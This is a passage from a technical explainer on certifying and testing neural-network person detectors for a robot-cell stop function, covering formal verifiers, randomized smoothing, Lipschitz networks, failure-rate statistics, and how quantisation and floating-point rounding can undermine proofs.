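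One group comes closer to person detection, using a simplified object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to prove is that at least one detection box still finds the object after any allowed change. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 cases, with an average of five minutes per case. A stop function needs much the same property, since a single detection of the worker is enough to stop the arm.

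Like other programs, verifiers contain errors. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. One tool, SobolBox, sometimes reports a property as proved after only a well-organised search, a method its developer describes as unsound. A buyer who reads "verified" in a supplier's report should ask which tool produced the result and whether its method yields proofs.

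Such errors can be hard to spot. On small image transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT may have a better method, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and this group contains almost no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. An assessor should rely on the 123 until another tool confirms the rest. Researchers are developing verifiers that write out each proof so that a smaller, simpler program can check it, and the organisers hope to require this eventually.

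### Training a network so that proofs succeed

A network trained in the ordinary way is usually hard to verify, because its intervals widen in every layer. Developers can use certified training to keep them narrow. Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst image that an attack happens to find, which may be lower than the true worst case. Certified training adds the loss calculated from the network's bounds, which may be higher than the true worst case but never lower. One current method, MTL-IBP, simply mixes the two:

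loss = α · (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss under attack)

A larger α makes proofs easier but usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that, surprisingly, simple intervals give the best results when developers train with them. Simple intervals failed even on the network with two inputs, but training can adjust the weights until this crude method is good enough.

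The competition included networks trained in this way. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 per value, one had 83.5 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 66.0 per cent certified accuracy. The corresponding network for changes of up to 8/255 had 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. The best adversarially trained network for changes of that size is 36 points more accurate on unaltered images, though it has a different design and no proof of robustness.

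Proofs for these networks also still take a long time. The organiser who supplied them ran 60,000 verification tasks, and 2,994 remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the candidate networks for one method. Shortening the time limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and produced the same ranking.

In their comparison, they tuned old and new methods equally carefully and found that the newer ones were clearly better only for small changes. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, progress had stalled, and the original interval method was still among the best for developers who value ordinary accuracy. They also found that researchers commonly choose their settings on the test images. When the team used separate images instead, every result got worse. An aviation auditor, who expects strictly separate training, validation and test data, would therefore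 have to discount most published figures.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can be used on networks that are too large or complicated for bounds, because it needs no knowledge of their internal structure. It makes many copies of the image, adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every value, classifies each copy and outputs the most frequent answer. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the answers.

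Suppose the leading answer has a probability of at least p₁ under the noise and every other answer has at most p₂. The voted answer then cannot change as long as the total change, √(Σ δᵢ²), stays below

r = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33.

For the robot cell, suppose the brightness values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25. If "person" has a probability of at least 0.99 and "empty" at most 0.01, the radius is 0.125 × 4.65 = 0.58. To stay within this radius, an equal change to all 150,528 values in the image can be at most 0.58 / √150,528 = 0.0015 each, or about 0.4 grey levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

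The certificate is correct, but it does not cover the printed jacket, because a patch changes the image by far more than this limit. A patch covering 1 per cent of the pixels affects about 1,505 values. Changing each by half the range gives a total change of √(1,505 × 0.5²), or about 19, which is 33 times the radius.

The makers could try to enlarge the radius, but this soon becomes impractical. To be 99.9 per cent confident that the probability is at least 0.99, they need about 690 noisy copies, all classified as "person". To double the radius with the same noise, they would need to show a probability of about 0.999998, which takes roughly four million copies. They could instead use stronger noise, but a σ of 0.25 already corresponds to 64 grey levels, while the dark coat and the cabinet behind it may differ by only 10.

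Higher confidence takes little extra computation by comparison. Reducing the chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies, to about 1,375. But even with 690 copies of each image, processing 20 images a second requires almost 14,000 passes through the network every second. As Cullen and colleagues note, many processors can share this work, but the small computer inside a robot cell probably can't do it alone.

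The guarantee also applies to the voting system as a whole, not to the network alone. If the makers calculate certificates in the laboratory but deliver the network without the noise and the vote, those certificates do not apply to the product.

### Lipschitz bounds

A network's Lipschitz constant, L, is the most by which it can amplify a difference between two inputs. If L is 1 and two images are 0.1 apart, their lists of scores are at most 0.1 apart. In the worst case the highest score falls while the second-highest rises by the same amount, which closes the gap between them √2 times as fast. The answer is therefore stable within the radius

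r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

The robot cell's image with scores of 4.1 for "person" and 2.3 for "empty" has a margin of 1.8. With L = 1, the radius is 1.27, or about 0.8 grey levels per value. The calculation takes one pass through the network and a subtraction, so the cell could do it for every image while running.

The formula helps little with an ordinary network, because L is unknown and probably large. Engineers can bound L by multiplying the layers' constants, but if each of 20 layers can double a difference, the bound is about a million and the radius shrinks to about a millionth. The true constant is usually lower, because the worst cases of successive layers rarely coincide.

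Designers therefore build each layer with a constant of at most 1, so that the product is also at most 1. They typically use tables of weights that rotate or mirror a list of numbers without stretching it. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the weights in this form during training. The first adds a penalty that pushes the weights towards this form, but they rarely reach it exactly, so the strict guarantee is lost. The second uses a formula to convert any set of numbers into a permitted table. The third restricts each training step to moving from one permitted table to another. Training must also widen the gap between the scores, because otherwise the certificates are correct but close to zero.

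This rules out some popular designs. Many current vision models use transformers, whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built substitutes for these layers, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of other networks.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained the largest networks of this kind, with up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, one network classified 57.0 per cent of unaltered images correctly and had 41.2 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, or 0.14. Another, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0 and 22.4 per cent, compared with 18.8 and 14.2 per cent for an earlier Lipschitz network. Accuracy was still rising with network size. But the best ordinary networks classify 91 per cent of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. A radius of 0.14 also allows an average change of less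 than a tenth of a grey level on an image the size of the robot cell's.

### Choosing a method

| | Bound propagation and exact search | Randomized smoothing | Lipschitz bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable networks | Existing ones, preferably small or with few free inputs | Almost any that tolerates noise | Only those designed for it from the start |
| Perturbation set | Ranges for each input and other linear limits | Usually a limit on the total change | Usually a limit on the total change |
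| Result | Proof, counterexample or no answer in time | Proof with a small, stated chance of error | Proof |
| Computing | Seconds to hours per case, before delivery | Hundreds of passes per decision | One pass per decision |

Bound propagation suits a network that reads a few dozen sensors in a process plant, because the engineers can state a permitted range for each sensor. Smoothing may be the only option for a company that depends on a large network from a supplier and cannot retrain it. Lipschitz networks make sense if the machine needs a stability margin for each new input and the task is easy enough that the loss of accuracy is acceptable.

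Published results offer little further help with the choice. Cullen and colleagues criticise the lack of comparisons across the three families and note that VNN-COMP compares only bound-based methods. They also report that Lipschitz methods can be ten times as fast as smoothing but often yield smaller certificates. A manufacturer will have to test the candidates on its own images and computer.

### Whether a certificate implies security

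Cullen and colleagues accept the mathematics but dispute what users conclude from it. A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that changes the network's answer. Researchers usually describe it as the distance within which no adversarial example exists, but that holds only if the network's answer for the starting image is correct, and a running machine has no label to check that answer against.

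The difference matters if someone has already attacked the image. Suppose a pattern has changed the network's answer from "person" to "empty". The nearest different answer may now be the correct one, and the certificate guarantees that small disturbances will not correct the mistake. Cullen and colleagues describe the extreme case of a classifier that gives the same answer for every input and so always receives a certificate. A robot-cell network that always outputs "empty" would be certified on every image but would never stop the robot when a person was present.

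They conclude that a certificate does not indicate whether an input is genuine or attacked. It may even help an attacker by showing how much an image must be altered before the model's answer can change, so they advise giving certificates only to people with trusted access. They worry most that companies will hear the word "guarantee" and neglect other protection, which would make certificates "security theater".

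The constant classifier example is enough to establish the main point, but a certificate is still informative. Suppose attackers can change an image by at most ε in total, and the network would have recognised the worker in the untouched image. If the attack succeeds, the untouched image gets a different answer and lies within ε of the altered one, so the certificate for the altered image must be smaller than ε. A certificate of ε or more therefore shows that no attack within that limit has changed the answer, although the network may already have been wrong about the untouched image.

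The certificate's value then depends on whether real attackers stay within ε. Someone who invisibly alters an image file might, but someone who wears a printed pattern of size 19 can push the image so far into the region classified as "empty" that the result gets a full certificate of 0.58. Cullen and colleagues note that rotating or shifting an image also usually takes it outside the set. In the robot cell, a cleaner who knocks the camera slightly sideways changes the pixel values along every edge in the image.

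Supporters of certificates reply that partial protection is better than none. Cullen and colleagues answer that it can make people complacent. That is a fair warning about marketing, but it applies less to a test report that states exactly what was proved. In the laboratory, people have confirmed that each image shows a worker. If the perturbation set also describes changes that really occur, a proof establishes that none of those changes makes the network miss that worker.

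Haze is a good candidate for verification in the robot cell. For a given photograph x, only the contrast t and the haze brightness g can vary in the haze formula, t·x + (1 − t)·g. Engineers can place this calculation in front of the network as an extra layer whose two inputs are t and the product (1 − t)·g. The verifier then has two free inputs, fewer than ACAS Xu has, instead of 150,528. Dividing the range of each input into 100 parts gives only 10,000 cases.

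VNN-COMP includes a comparable set of tasks in which five numbers control an artificial camera image of a vehicle ahead. The networks have up to 68 million parameters, and the best tools decided 20 of the 21 tasks. Those proofs cover generated images, so their relevance to real ones depends on how realistic the generated images are. The haze formula likewise needs to be checked against photographs taken on dusty days.

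A physically meaningful set can still be too small to matter. Another group of tasks in the competition covers movements of an indoor camera, typically of a hundredth of a millimetre, and the leading tools decided 99 of the 100. A bracket beside a moving robot arm will shift by more than that, so a proof for such a set would add almost nothing to the robot cell's evidence.

### Why nobody can write down "person"

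The ACAS Xu engineers could describe danger in the same quantities that the network receives. The robot cell's makers can't, because their network receives 150,528 brightness values and no known formula separates the combinations that show a person from those that don't. If they had one, they could program it directly and would not need a trained network. Brau and colleagues write that certifying correctness would require access to the truth while the system is running, and that no current approach comes close.

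Verifiers of image networks therefore work from labelled photographs. They prove that the network recognises the person in one photograph and in every image near it, which leaves almost all images of people uncovered. If sensor noise changes every pixel value by one grey level between two photographs of a motionless worker, the photographs are about 1.5 apart, while the smoothing certificate covered a distance of only 0.58. Hardly any image from the running cell will therefore lie inside the certified region of a test image, even if the worker, the coat and the light are the same. Much larger regions don't solve this, because they also contain images in which the worker is no longer visible.

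Tools for writing formal requirements don't remove the problem. *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a 2021 slide deck by Brat, describes two that NASA uses. FRET translates structured English sentences into logic and checks whether any system could satisfy them all. It could then express the order of events but not probabilities, so it could not have handled the clause that allows the robot cell's network 1.2 missed stops per million entries. Prophecy extracts rules of the form "whenever the input meets this condition, the output is that" from the finished network, then tries to prove them. Such a rule describes what the network does, so an engineer still has to decide whether the network should do it.

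Some parts of the robot-cell requirement can be written formally without defining a person. For example, if someone covers the lens, all the brightness values in the image are nearly equal. The makers can require the network to output "person", so that the arm stops, for every image in which no two brightness values differ by more than five steps. This rule covers a region of inputs and needs no labels, and a verifier can look for a proof or a counterexample.

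The makers could also base part of the decision on physical quantities. A small network might set the arm's speed from a scanner's measurements of the nearest object's distance and approach speed. "The speed must be zero whenever the distance is below one metre" is then a complete specification, and current verifiers could probably check it in seconds. The rule applies to any object, so nobody has to define what a person is.

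## Estimating the failure rate from tests

The robot cell's SIL 2 target is a rate of less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. An attack can't establish that rate because it finds only a single failure, and neither can a proof that covers only images close to a single photograph. For software in general, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) likewise notes that a counterexample shows that failure is possible but not whether it happens too often. To estimate the rate, the makers have to run the system on a random sample of the situations it will meet and count the missed stops.

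### The rule of three

Suppose the stop function fails with probability p at each entry, and the entries are independent of one another. The chance of n entries in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large p could be before such a clean record becomes implausible, and usually draw the line at a chance of 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n for small p.

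The 200 faultless entries at the trade fair give a limit of 3/200, the 1.5 per cent mentioned earlier. "95 per cent confidence" means that a system with a failure rate above this limit would complete 200 entries without a fault less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the system has a 95 per cent chance of having a failure rate below the limit.

The robot cell's SIL 2 target allows 2.4 failures per million entries. Showing that the cell meets this target takes 3 / (2.4 × 10⁻⁶) = 1.25 million entries without a missed stop. One cell would need 3 million hours to record that many entries, and 342 cells would need a year. The network is allowed only half of the failures, so showing that it meets its limit takes 2.5 million entries.

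*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of object detection with laser scanners, shows that these figures are minimums for a broad class of statistical tests. A good system can also fail the test by chance. A cell with half the permitted failure rate would complete 1.25 million entries without a missed stop only 22 per cent of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would still fail about one test in four. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore calculates the number of tests from the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one.

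### After a failure or a new version

The makers can plan a test that allows a few failures, but it has to be longer than one that allows none. The table applies the usual 95 per cent limits to the whole stop function.

| Failures allowed | Limit on p after n entries | Entries needed | Cells running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1.25 million | 342 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 1.98 million | 542 |
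| 2 | 6.30/n | 2.62 million | 719 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 3.23 million | 885 |

They have to choose the row before they start testing. If they plan for no failures, see one and then extend the test to 1.98 million entries, a cell exactly at the limit passes 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the same problem for road tests under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a driving system works as designed but not well enough. If a hazardous event occurs during a test planned for none, the developers cannot simply drive further and may have to modify the vehicle and begin a new test.

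A modified system needs new evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observed that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be a long run without failures. This applies even more to a neural network, because retraining can change every weight. If the robot cell's makers retrain every three months, they need about 1,370 cells running at once to finish each test before the next retraining.

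The makers can save some of this work by testing new networks on old video recordings, provided they don't train on those recordings or study the failures in them. If they plan to test up to ten versions on the same recordings, and their developers learn only whether each version passed, the 3 in the formula becomes 5.3 and the test needs 2.2 million recorded entries. Once the developers see which entries a version missed, they can tune the next version to those entries, and the calculation no longer holds.

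A change in the factory can also invalidate a test result. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that common models of vehicle safety assume a constant failure rate, although software updates and changing environments can alter it. Similarly, a test of 1,370 robot cells from June to August would include hardly any people in winter coats, so the measured failure rate might not hold in winter.

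### Images, entries and workers

Each entry should count as one trial, however many images the camera takes. Successive images show the same person in the same coat and light, so if the network misses the person in one, it will probably do so in the next. A camera that takes 20 images a second records 1,200 during a one-minute entry. In 104 days, a manufacturer with one cell would collect 1.25 million images, but from only about 1,040 entries. If there were no failures in those entries, the limit would be 0.29 per cent, which still allows a dangerous failure every 35 days.

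Entries can also be correlated. If 40 people work at the cell and the network's errors depend mainly on a person's build and clothing, a year's 3,650 entries are closer to 40 independent trials than to 3,650. The makers should treat the entry as the smallest unit and report how many people, coats and factories the entries cover.

The failure rate also depends on whether errors tend to occur together across images, which the score on single images does not measure. The robot cell's network missed 15 of 1,000 unaltered images of people. Suppose it receives four images of a person while there is still time to stop the arm, and detecting the person in one of them is enough. If errors in the four images were independent, the network would miss all four with probability 0.015⁴, or about 0.05 per million entries, far below its allowance of 1.2. If the errors always occurred together, it would miss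 15,000 per million.

The failure probability also depends on the rule for combining the answers. Pai gives the general rule that a system needing x detections in n inputs fails after n − x + 1 misses. Suppose the makers want fewer unnecessary stops and require two detections in four images. Three misses then cause a failure, and even with independent errors the probability rises to 13 per million entries, eleven times the allowance.

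Robust accuracy is even further from a failure rate, because it does not measure how often harmful changes occur in the doorway. The laboratory also chose the images, so their mix of people, light and clothing may not match the factory's.

### The limits described in 1993

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers aircraft software that reads ten inputs a second and may have a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. The probability of failure per input can then be no more than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that rate, observing a single failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one test system, or 114 years with 10,000.

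They also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from the improvement after each repair. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take 340,000 years. A neural network has no separate faults to remove one by one, so these models suit it even less.

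The robot cell's target is much less demanding. Butler and Finelli call rates from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ per hour "moderate reliability", and they found that systems with infrequent inputs can be practical to test if each test is quick. If volunteers walked through a test doorway every ten seconds, eight hours a day, they would complete 1.25 million entries in 434 days, or in 44 days with ten doorways. A large company could afford this, but bored volunteers do not behave like workers on a night shift, and most of their entries would repeat earlier ones.

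Littlewood and Strigini reached similar limits by a different route. For an observer with no previous knowledge of a program, they calculated the chance that it runs for a further time t after running for t₀ without failure:

R = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If nothing is known beforehand about the failure rate, a system that has run for a year without failure has a 50 per cent chance of running for another year without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of a further million is only 0.1 per cent. Claiming a higher chance requires other evidence, such as the developer's record with similar products. Under the same assumption of ignorance, a developer that has succeeded in all eight earlier projects has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding in the ninth, but only if the projects are truly similar and someone has established that all eight met their targets.

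### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Bayesian methods combine test results with what an assessor believed beforehand. They usually require a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which few assessors could justify. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a few statements of belief. This method considers every distribution compatible with those statements and finds the lowest confidence that any of these distributions gives.

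Suppose the assessor of the robot cell is 75 per cent sure, from the development records, that the failure probability is at most 0.24 per million entries, a tenth of the limit. In the worst compatible case, it is exactly 0.24 with probability 75 per cent and just above 2.4 with probability 25 per cent. After m million entries without a failure, the confidence that the cell meets its limit is

0.75·e^(−0.24m) / (0.75·e^(−0.24m) + 0.25·e^(−2.4m)).

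This reaches 95 per cent after 855,000 entries instead of 1.25 million. The reduction is modest, and it depends on a strong initial belief that nobody yet knows how to justify for an image classifier.

The formula still assumes that tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how optimistic this assumption can be, using a target of one failure in 10,000 demands from the safety assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. If tests are independent, 99 per cent confidence in meeting the target takes between 10,000 and 100,000 demands. But if every test must have the same result as the first, a system slightly worse than the target has a probability of almost 0.9999 of passing all of them, however many there are.

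Even a small suspicion of this kind changes the robot cell's result. If the assessor allows a 5 per cent chance that the cell misses its target and the tests are completely correlated, the conservative confidence never exceeds about 90 per cent. It peaks near 1.5 million entries and then falls, to at most 58 per cent after ten million. It falls because even a cell with only 0.24 failures per million entries should have failed two or three times by then, so a perfect record suggests that the tests were too easy or that the checking program overlooks failures. Salako and Zhao found cases in which, for the same reason, a few isolated failures eventually justify more confidence than none.

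### Weighting robustness by how the system is used

A more direct way to use robustness results is to weight them by the operational profile, the probability of each kind of input in actual use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the possible inputs into small cells (unrelated to robot cells). For each cell i, they estimate the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls inside it and the share λᵢ of the cell that the network gets wrong. The probability of an error on a random input is then

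λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ.

They tested the method on points in a square, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). For the two image datasets, they examined only the most frequently used cells.

| Data | Error on test data | Average error over the cells | Weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| Small photographs | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

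The weighting matters most for the digits, where errors are concentrated in rarely used cells. It raises the estimate for the points because inputs are most common near the boundary between the two classes, where the network makes its mistakes. The photographs took almost seven seconds per cell, or 43 hours for 23,000 cells.

An assessor should check the confidence limits. For the points, Zhao and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.4899 per cent, barely above the estimate. Their formula gives this result only if the number listed as the variance, 0.000004, is actually the standard deviation. If it is a variance, the limit is about 0.9 per cent.

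In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the method to larger images by compressing each image to a few numbers and sampling the cells at random. They applied it to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other equipment, and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of sign. Adversarial training made the underwater vehicle's network more reliable. On the wheeled robot it cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness. The weighted estimate is useful here because it measures ordinary errors and lack of robustness on the same scale.

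Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions. Three would cause trouble in the robot cell:

- The collected data have the same mixture as real use. Developers usually balance their training data instead, with as many images of people as of empty doorways.
- All images in a cell deserve the same label. A dark coat and the cabinet behind it may differ by only 10 brightness steps, so the cells would have to be very small.
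- The network does better than chance in every cell. When a cell contains no labelled image, the method takes the network's own most common answer as the truth.

The last assumption is the most dangerous. If the network always outputs "empty" for a dark coat in front of the dark cabinet, and nobody has a labelled image of that case, the method records a perfect result. The paper acknowledges this weakness and suggests labelling such regions, but someone has to find them first.

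### Simulation and rare events

Estimating a rare failure rate takes more tests than showing that the rate is below a limit. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), simple random simulation needs about 10^(r+2) runs to estimate a probability of 10^(−r) to within 10 per cent. For 2.4 failures per million, this means about 42 million simulated entries.

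Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations needed by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose one entry in a million involves a person in a dark coat in front of the dark cabinet. The makers simulate 10,000 entries, half from the ordinary mixture and half with the coat and cabinet. Each failure in the second half counts as 2 millionths of a failure. If the network misses the person in 1,000 of those 5,000 entries, the contribution to the failure probability is 1,000 × 0.000002 / 10,000, or 0.2 per million. Simple random simulation would need a million entries to produce the combination once on average.

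*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states the main condition, that the altered mixture must include every situation in which the system can fail. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) first searches for regions prone to failure, then samples them heavily but keeps part of the ordinary mixture. This prevents any single result from getting a very large weight; in the example, no failure can have a weight above two.

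The ordinary half of the tests offers little protection against a danger nobody thought of. Suppose steam on the lens, which the simulation includes but the makers have not singled out, causes a missed stop in one entry in 10,000. That is more than 40 times the permitted rate, yet there is a 61 per cent chance that 5,000 ordinary entries would reveal no such failure. Calculating the weights also requires a frequency for each situation, and confirming "one in a million" for the coat and cabinet would take millions of observed entries.

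Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so other doubts had become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers are correct. For a camera, another doubt is whether the simulated images are realistic. The makers can use simulation to choose which entries to stage in a real doorway, but a simulated failure rate is no more accurate than the simulated coats, steam and light.

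### Why an attacker breaks the statistics

All these calculations assume that inputs arrive with some stable probability. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) advises testers to look for adversarial examples that are fairly likely to occur in use, because looking for others wastes the testing budget. This is good advice for accidental failures, but attackers choose their inputs, so it can lead testers to skip the ones an attacker would use.

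A pattern printed on a jacket adds practically nothing to λ until someone wears it. One successful attack in 20 years is one dangerous failure every 175,000 hours, nearly six times the rate that SIL 2 allows. Past experience can't predict how often attacks will happen, because the frequency can jump on the day somebody posts the pattern online. The same pattern will probably work on every cell with the same weights, so the 342 cells that helped to average out accidental errors could all fail together.

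The makers should leave attacks out of the failure-rate calculation, say so openly and report the search for patterns separately. Including attacks could mean multiplying the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds, but there is no data on the first probability, and the second changes as the attacker learns.

### Whether to demand a number at all

Engineers have argued about numerical targets for software since long before neural networks. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini describe respected practitioners who firmly oppose such targets, consider it infeasible to measure the effects of design faults, and see the attempt as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Others cite the same difficulty to defend the aviation approach, which sets no failure probability for software. IEC 61508 takes a middle position. According to *Software Reliability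 and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but acknowledges that very high reliability is extremely hard to show this way.

Littlewood and Strigini reply that engineers who quantify a plant's other risks should quantify the software's too. Without numbers, nobody can settle which development practices prevent accidents. If a calculation shows that there is too little evidence, that is also a useful warning for the people who have to decide. They add that good development practice is evidence that a program may contain no faults, which is different from evidence of a particular failure rate.

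Because of that distinction, the case for estimating a failure rate is stronger for neural networks than for ordinary software. A short program that closes a valve might be perfect, and a careful review can make this believable. Nobody expects an image classifier to be perfect, so the question is how often it will miss people in use. Dong and colleagues also hold that machine learning explicitly requires probabilistic claims.

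The critics' warning about self-delusion still applies to the choice of target. If the makers require no more than 1.2 missed stops per million entries and then test only 12,000 entries, they will be tempted to count images or assume independence until the result meets the requirement. It is more honest to set a target they can test. Clause 5 of the robot-cell requirement allows one missed stop per 1,000 entries in each condition, and showing this takes about 3,000 entries per condition without a missed stop. Testing five conditions at their two extremes gives 32 combinations, or 96,000 staged entries, which would take about 33 working days in one doorway at one entry every ten seconds. For ordinary use, ten cells running for a year without a missed stop would support a limit of about one missed stop in 12,000 entries. That is still nearly 70 times the 1.2 per million allowed for the network,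 and only equipment that can stop the arm without the network can make up the difference.

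## Keeping the result valid in the installed system

The robot cell runs a compressed copy of its network on a small computer and depends on a camera that ages. Several of these differences from the developers' workstation matter, so evidence gathered there doesn't apply to the cell.

### Compression to fewer bits

Quantisation makes a network smaller and faster by rounding its weights, and often the values that pass between its layers, to a limited set of levels. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, an 8-bit version stores them in steps of about 0.008. A 4-bit version uses steps of about 0.14, so it rounds a weight of 0.35 to 0.29.

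The damage may hardly show on ordinary images. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) compressed the weights of several image classifiers to 4 bits. One classifier lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs, but 5.6 points (from 39.5 to 33.8 per cent) under the most severe change in contrast. Dust also reduces contrast, so the robot cell could suffer a similar loss, which its makers could easily miss if they checked the compressed network only on clear images. ResNet-50 lost almost no accuracy in the published comparisons, but it was barely compressed, since its size fell only from 98 to 91 megabytes.

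Engineers can sometimes calculate a guaranteed limit on the error that compression adds. Suppose compression can change each score by at most 0.2, and a proof for the original network guarantees a margin of at least 0.5 for "person". In the worst case, the "person" score falls by 0.2 and the competing score rises by 0.2, so the compressed network still has a margin of 0.1. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, calculated such limits for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Their more precise method gave limits 70 to 85 per cent narrower than an existing tool's when the inputs could vary only slightly, but the existing tool did better for larger variations. The robot cell's network has far more inputs, so its makers will have to rely mainly on repeating their tests.

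### How rounding can break a proof

Computers also round while a network is running. Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits, and a network that calculates the margin of "person" over "empty" as

margin = 100 + x + x − 100 − 0.5.

Suppose x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 for every image in the perturbation set. In exact arithmetic the hundreds cancel, so the margin is 2x − 0.5, which is at least 0.3. This proves that the ideal network outputs "person" for every image in the set.

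With x = 0.4, the order of the additions changes the installed network's output. The three-digit computer starts with 100 + 0.4 = 100.4 and rounds it to 100. The second addition is also lost to rounding. Subtracting 100 and then 0.5 leaves a margin of −0.5, so the network outputs "empty". If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101, and the margin is 0.5.

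Ordinary 32-bit numbers carry about seven digits, so the rounding errors are much smaller, but they can still invalidate a proof. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used a verifier that is supposed to decide every case exactly. They dimmed images until the verifier could only just prove the network robust, then searched the permitted perturbations for an image that changed the running network's answer. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the network's calculations. In 82 of the 320 cases they found an image that contradicted the proof, and every implementation failed at least once. This is not an error rate for ordinary images, because the test images had been adjusted to be barely provable.

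In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed that someone could deliberately make a classifier's accuracy depend on how a computer does its arithmetic. They built hidden switches into a digit classifier using sums such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. One version classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11 per cent in 32-bit. Another classified 98.11 per cent correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at once, but only 0.11 per cent when it handled them one at a time. Laboratories often test images in batches, whereas the robot cell has to process each image as it arrives.

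All the verifiers tested detected the switch that depended on batch size, but none detected the one that depended on precision or the hardest of three that depended on the order of additions. That last switch did not come on in any of the eight environments tested, but a sound verifier should still have allowed for it.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for certified test images for which rounding made the certificate false. The search found none for three normally trained networks at the usual perturbation sizes. Murray then added to the networks large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic. This hardly changed the networks' accuracy, but the same search found that 24 of 9,549 certificates for handwritten digits and 7.9 per cent of those for CIFAR-10 photographs were false.

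Rounding is therefore mainly a concern when the weights come from someone the makers have no reason to trust. When the makers trained the network themselves, compression and dust deserve attention first. Makers who bought the network need to know who could have altered it before delivery. *Sicherheit für Edge AI neu denken* (Bos and Sawyer, 2026) calls for an unbroken chain of trust that covers the model, its data and the software that runs it.

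### Remedies for rounding

The easiest precaution is to prove robustness for a slightly larger perturbation set than necessary. Jia and Rinard warn that this does not guarantee robustness, because a manipulated network can have errors much larger than the extra margin allows for.

A verifier can instead account for rounding errors in its proof. Murray's method does this for Lipschitz certificates and takes milliseconds per image. In 32-bit arithmetic, four of five image networks kept at least 98.3 per cent of their certified accuracy, and the CIFAR-10 network kept 76.6 per cent. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method could not certify any images.

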